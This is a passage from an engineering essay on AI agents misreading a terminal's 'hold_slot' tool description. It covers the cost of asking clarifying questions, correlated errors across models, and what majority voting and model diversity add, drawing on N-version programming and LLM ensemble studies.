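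Not asking takes time too. In AM-Bench, agents with unclear context used about 66,600 more tokens per run than agents with complete information. Huang and colleagues think part of the extra work went into finding and comparing possible data sources, work that a single answer could have replaced.

The more serious objection is that an agent that confidently misreads a description won't ask about it. If all forty carriers' agents are sure that holds are free, none of them will use a help tool, and the yard will fill up. Better calibration would reduce this problem but probably not remove it, because the models' confidence comes from a convention they share.

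The harness can get around this by making the agent ask when the description lacks certain information, rather than when the model is unsure. Before the agent first uses any tool that changes something, the harness could require it to copy out the words that state who pays, when the effect ends and how to undo it. If the agent can't find words for one of these, it asks. For the original `hold_slot`, it would find none about payment and would ask, even if it was sure that holds are free. This is a narrower task than judging whether a description is ambiguous, which models do badly. But a model could still copy out a phrase that doesn't state what was required, so an agent developer should test the checklist on descriptions with known gaps. The terminal can also require a price quote before every hold, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to ask.

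Asking may not help if the answer comes from a model that tends to misread the description in the same way. Suppose the terminal's help tool uses a model from the same family as the caller's and has only the original description. In the first invented test result above, models treated the hold as free in 80% of runs, so the help tool would probably confirm the mistake about four times in five. A wrong confirmation is worse than no answer, because it gives the agent what looks like an official statement that holds are free. Because the help tool serves all forty carriers, it could also spread the misreading to agents that had read the text correctly.

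The answer has to come from the rules that produce the invoice. The safest help tool for price questions uses no model. It takes a tool's name and a topic, such as "cost", and returns the current entry from the billing system. If the terminal accepts free-text questions, it should give its model those entries, have the model quote the entry it relies on, and run the release-test scenarios on the help tool as well. A wrong entry would still mislead everyone, but the terminal would only have to correct it in one place.

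### A rule for the reader of hold_slot

Whether to ask depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L the cost of acting on it if it is, and c the cost of a question, including any delay. Without asking, the expected loss is pL. If a question corrects a wrong reading with probability a, the expected loss after asking is (1 − a)pL, plus the cost c. The agent should therefore ask when

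a × p × L > c

Suppose an agent considers leaving three spare slots open for a day at $15 an hour each. If the hold isn't free, the bill is 3 × 24 × $15 = $1,080. A call to the help tool costs about $0.10 in computing and delay. A phone call from the dispatcher to the terminal takes five minutes, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. The table assumes that both give the right answer, so a = 1.

| Situation | p | L | Expected loss | Use the help tool ($0.10)? | Phone the terminal ($5)? |
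|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, three spare slots for a day | 3% | $1,080 | $32.40 | yes | yes, if there is no help tool |
| Original description, one slot for two hours | 3% | $30 | $0.90 | yes | no |
| New description, three spare slots for a day | 0.1% | $1,080 | $1.08 | yes | no |
| New description, one slot for two hours | 0.1% | $30 | $0.03 | no | no |

In the first row, the agent is 97% sure that the hold is free and should still ask. The phone call is worth making whenever p is above $5 / $1,080, or about 0.5%. With this much money at stake, even an agent that is 99% sure should call.

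The weak point is p, because the agent has to estimate it. An agent that confidently misreads the description might put p at 0.01%, which makes the expected loss 11 cents, too little to justify the phone call. The harness should therefore set a minimum value for p whenever the description doesn't state an action's cost, its duration or how to undo it. It can base the minimum on how often the agent's past assumptions about such missing details were wrong. With a minimum of 1%, the expected loss for three spare slots is at least $10.80, so the agent asks.

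The value of a also matters. If the help tool's model shares the caller's misreading 80% of the time, a is 0.2. Asking the question is still worth the ten cents, but it removes only $6.48 of the $32.40. The remaining $25.92 is more than enough to justify the phone call, which an agent that simply trusts the confirmation would never make. The agent should lower p only if the answer cites the terminal's actual rules.

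Waiting can be expensive when slots are scarce. If there is a 10% chance that another carrier takes the slot during the phone call, and losing it would cost $200, the delay adds $20 to the cost of asking. The total is then $25, still below $32.40. The agent can do better by holding the one slot it needs, which costs at most $15 for the first hour, and asking before it adds the spares. In general, an agent can take a cheap step that it knows how to reverse, then ask before taking an expensive one.

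The carrier also needs to ask only once per version of the description. If it uses `hold_slot` 200 times before the text changes, a $5 phone call costs 2.5 cents per use. The harness should store the answer with the version it applies to and discard it when the description changes. Otherwise, the answer will become one more outdated copy. The stored answer should leave out the hourly rate, as the new description does.

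The rule leaves out the harm to other carriers. An agent that weighs only its own $1,080 may decide not to ask, even though its spare slots bring the yard closer to the 12 mistaken holders that would jam it. A jam hurts the terminal more than any one carrier, so the terminal has a reason to keep the help tool free and to send its own question to the dispatcher when the yard is nearly full.

It should also keep a log of what agents ask. If ten carriers' agents want to know what a hold costs, the answer belongs in the description. A lack of questions is harder to interpret, since the text may be clear or every agent may be confidently misreading it.

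## How much it helps to use different models

An agent that is sure of a wrong reading won't ask about it, so a carrier might have a second model check the first, or ask several models and take the majority answer. The forty carriers might also happen to use different models, which could keep them from all misreading a field the same way. Using different models helps against mistakes that one model makes and others don't. It helps much less against a misreading that most models share, and a majority vote can even make that misreading more likely.

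Suppose a carrier asks three randomly chosen models what an unconfirmed hold costs, and each has the same chance t of misreading the description. The majority is wrong with probability

3t²(1 − t) + t³

If t is 10%, the vote lowers the chance of a misreading to 2.8%. If t is 80%, as it might be for the original `hold_slot`, the vote raises the chance to 90%, or to 94% with five models. Voting favours the reading that most models give, so it can reduce misreadings of most descriptions and still make them more likely for the one that jams the yard.

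Nobody appears to have tested votes or second models on tool descriptions. The evidence comes from programs, exam questions and true-or-false claims.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The programs read radar data and used fifteen conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

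Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the shared failures, since every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

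The common faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the specification required. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification. They had corrected the flaws that an earlier experiment exposed, and if a programmer's question revealed another, they sent the answer to everyone. So a provider that perfects its description should still expect some errors to coincide.

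Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that programs with apparently unrelated mistakes failed together because some inputs are difficult in several parts of the problem. They doubted that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would do much to prevent this.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five harnesses and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the same million inputs.

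Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different harness often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

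The fall in the average overstates how much voting helped. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all recorded failures, while the other 47 averaged 173. Any two sound programs could outvote the bad one. But voting couldn't correct the most common fault, which caused 419 failures, when two members of a group shared it. Groups that failed at least once averaged 416 failures.

The numbers fit the voting formula well. Eighteen of the 48 programs (38%) failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all eighteen had the common fault, 31% of the groups of three would contain at least two of them, which is close to the 32% of groups that failed. For this fault, a vote among three programs lowered the risk only from about 38% to 31%.

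### Hard text and unclear text

The common fault was a wrong shortcut in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. The specification was clear enough for a good programmer to get this right, and none of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed.

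A smaller group of failures did come from the wording. Two other conditions compare angles, and the specification doesn't make clear whether to use the angle inside or outside the corner. With the required rounding, the choice occasionally changes the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs used a different angle from the reference program, so they counted as wrong.

Ron and colleagues write in their introduction that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports a narrower claim, that most came from a hard part of the problem and a few from an unclear part. The proportions can differ elsewhere. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a later study of twenty programs, found seven faults that several programs shared. Most were trivial, but both of the difficult ones came from ambiguity.

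A second model is worth asking when a description is hard to understand but complete, because a stronger model may get it right where others fail. But the original `hold_slot` description doesn't include the price, so if one model in five correctly answers "billed by the hour", it has guessed, and a carrier can't tell which of the five answers is right.

### What a vote adds

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more problems to measure how much voting helps. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then drew groups of three or five from the rest and counted a group as successful if most of its programs passed every test.

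A single program succeeded 88% of the time on average, and a group of five succeeded 91% of the time. The researchers also calculated how much each group would have gained over a single program if its members had failed independently. The table shows how much of that gain the votes achieved.

| How the group was formed | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
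| One model | 27% | 24% |
| Different programming languages | 44% | 44% |
| One programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different prompts | 44% | 44% |
| One prompt | 41% | 42% |

Mixing models made the largest difference, while mixing prompts did almost nothing, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The choice of models mattered too. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs, but groups drawn from two weak models did worse than their average member.

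No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which succeeded 98% of the time. The most reliable pair succeeded 97% of the time. The models are fairly small or old, but the problems had precise specifications and only one correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues consider such problems a best case for independence, so voting may help even less when a tool description is vague.

They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. Differences in the agents' behavior could likewise hide a shared mistake from the terminal. One agent may hold four slots and use one, while another holds a single slot and never releases it, and both may result from the same false assumption that holds are free.

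A test on Colombian law had similar results for questions about text. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

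Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged only 74.6%, and the vote did better than 11 of them, so a carrier that can't test models beforehand might still gain from a vote. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a reason not to judge diversity by brand. That similarity fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models from different companies tend to share their errors.

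Adding more voters soon stops helping. If n voters have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged about 1,000 items, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, even a panel of unlimited size would be worth less than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

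*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that if every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, no vote or rule for choosing a model can be right on more than 1 − β. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so a provider that compares models two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together.

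Getting near the limit is also hard. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model would be right on a given question. The best captured 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero.

### More accuracy or more diversity

A carrier that can afford only one extra model has to decide what kind to buy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two things it could pay for. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

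p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Independent errors would give only the term p₁p₂, and the rest comes from the correlation. When both models have the same error rate, the relation is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The table applies the formula to a carrier whose first model misreads 10% of descriptions. The error rates are invented, but the correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them.

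| What checks the first model | Its error rate | r | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| A model from another family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| A more accurate model from the same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| A less accurate model from another family | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| A check with unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 2.0% |

Choosing a second model from a different family helps by less than one percentage point. Halving the second model's error rate helps more, even if that model comes from the same family as the first. If the model from the other family is wrong 15% of the time, the advantage of switching disappears.

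In one study, two models from different families were about as likely to both accept a false claim as two from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues gave true and false claims to 15 open-weight models from five families. They compared the families using probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With the other type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so different families did slightly worse.

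Part of that reversal is an artefact of two families that had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rate across families. When the researchers left them out, one type of probe showed no difference and the other still showed an advantage of about one point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A carrier should therefore test the pair it intends to use, on descriptions whose meaning it knows, instead of relying on the companies' names.

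Models from rival companies can also give matching written answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. In the table, "Expected" is the share of matching wrong answers that would occur by chance, given each model's preference for certain option letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected |
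|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus could be chance, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. With so few questions, the exact percentages are unreliable, but they still show that agreement between two companies' models doesn't prove their reading is correct.

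### Looking for shared errors without the answer

A carrier often doesn't know what a description is supposed to mean, so it can't calculate its models' error rates. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require the right answers. It gives each model two opposite claims in separate requests, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

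For `hold_slot`, the claims could be "An unconfirmed hold costs the carrier money" and "An unconfirmed hold costs the carrier nothing". The carrier can spot a contradiction without knowing the price, but the claims must be exact opposites. "A hold costs money" and "Releasing a hold costs nothing" can both be true, so the check would report an error even if a model was right to accept both.

The check misses what Gorbett and colleagues call *shared flips*, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Because their answers are consistent, no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish a shared flip from agreement on the truth. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset.

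The contradiction check has a serious gap because it can miss misreadings that models share. Two models that confidently treat holds as free will accept "costs nothing" and reject "costs money", so they will pass. The check catches even less when models rarely contradict themselves. A carrier can use it to spot confusion with little effort, but shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that the reading is correct.

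### When a second family is worth paying for

Suppose a wrong reading would cost a carrier $1,080, the price of three forgotten slots for a day. The carrier's first model misreads 10% of such descriptions, and it adds a model from another family with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the first model's. Both models misread the same description 3.3% of the time, so the second model catches the first model's errors on 6.7% of descriptions and saves about $72 per description on average. The two models disagree on about 13% of descriptions, and settling each disagreement with a $5 phone call adds an average of 67 cents per description. The carrier can store the result until the description changes, so the check is well worth its cost.

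If a misreading cost only a dollar, the same check would save 7 cents, less than the phone calls cost. The $72 figure is also an average over many descriptions. If 80% of models in every family misread a particular text, the second model will catch only one misreading in five.

The carrier gets more from two models if it treats disagreement as a reason to stop instead of letting one model override the other. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that work this way. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without it. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A carrier's agent could hold only the slot it needs until somebody settles the disagreement.

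Using one more accurate model is often better than using two, especially if the carrier's tools have hard but complete descriptions, which a capable model can work out. A model that misreads 3% of descriptions does slightly better alone than the pair above, and it creates no disagreements to settle. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest single model before building a group. A model from a second family makes most sense as an addition to a strong model, for expensive or irreversible actions, and only if it is nearly as accurate as the first.

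### If every agent runs on one model

A carrier may have to use a single model because of a contract, a security review or the price. Asking that model the same question repeatedly adds little. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question in at least 80% of Ding's 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Changing the order of presentation reveals more. Ding asked 48 of the multiple-choice questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. A carrier could show its model the tool list in several orders and ask the terminal about any reading that changes. This won't catch a misreading that stays the same in every order, such as treating holds as free.

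A local note can correct even a confident misreading because it adds the missing fact. For example, the carrier's harness could add "This terminal charges for holds by the hour until the carrier releases them" to the description before passing it to the model. The carrier should take this note from the terminal's billing rules, not from another model, and review it whenever the terminal changes the description.

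Ordinary software can provide a check that doesn't involve a model. For example, the harness could refuse to open a second hold until it has a price from the terminal. Such a rule doesn't interpret the description, so its failures have little to do with the model's. If they are unrelated, a rule that misses 20% of misreadings leaves 2.0% undetected (last row of the table above), while a second model that is wrong half as often leaves 3.3%. But the failures will be related if the programmer also believes that holds are free and sees no need for the rule.

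### What a mixture of models does for the terminal

The terminal can't choose which models its callers use. Even if its forty carriers use several model families, the mixture protects the yard only if each family's share is small enough.

Suppose the carriers are divided equally among several families. Each family independently has a 10% chance of misreading a given description, and when it does, all of its agents make the mistake. The yard jams when at least 12 carriers hold slots by mistake.

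| Number of families | Carriers in each | At least one family misreads | The yard jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 13 or 14 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 10 | 34% | 5% |
| 8 | 5 | 57% | 4% |

Jams are more common with two or three model families than with one, because each family is large enough to jam the yard by itself and there are more families that could misread the description. These jams are smaller, though, and leave some carriers that understood the description. With four families, a jam occurs only if two misread at once. The table also overstates the benefit of having four or eight families, because families that learned the same training convention won't misread independently. If every family has learned that holds are free, the number of families makes no difference.

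Mixing models can also cause disputes that a shared misreading wouldn't. Suppose one carrier's agent knows that holds are billed and another's believes they are free. The first agrees to give the second a slot it is holding in exchange for a later one. The first assumes that the second will pay the hourly charge from then on, while the second assumes there is nothing to pay. Neither agent notices the difference, because both call it a hold. If both had believed that holds are free, they would have agreed with each other, and the only dispute would have been with the terminal.

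The terminal therefore wants its callers to use different models but to read the description the same way, and it can influence only how they read it. Different models are most useful to the terminal before it releases the description, when a disagreement among them shows which sentence to rewrite. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports on twenty programs that had 61 distinct faults. Comparing the programs' outputs in pairs during testing could have eliminated about 90% of these faults, and comparing them in groups of five could have exposed four of the seven shared faults that pairs would miss. To find misreadings that such comparisons miss, the terminal needs the expected outcomes from its own billing system.
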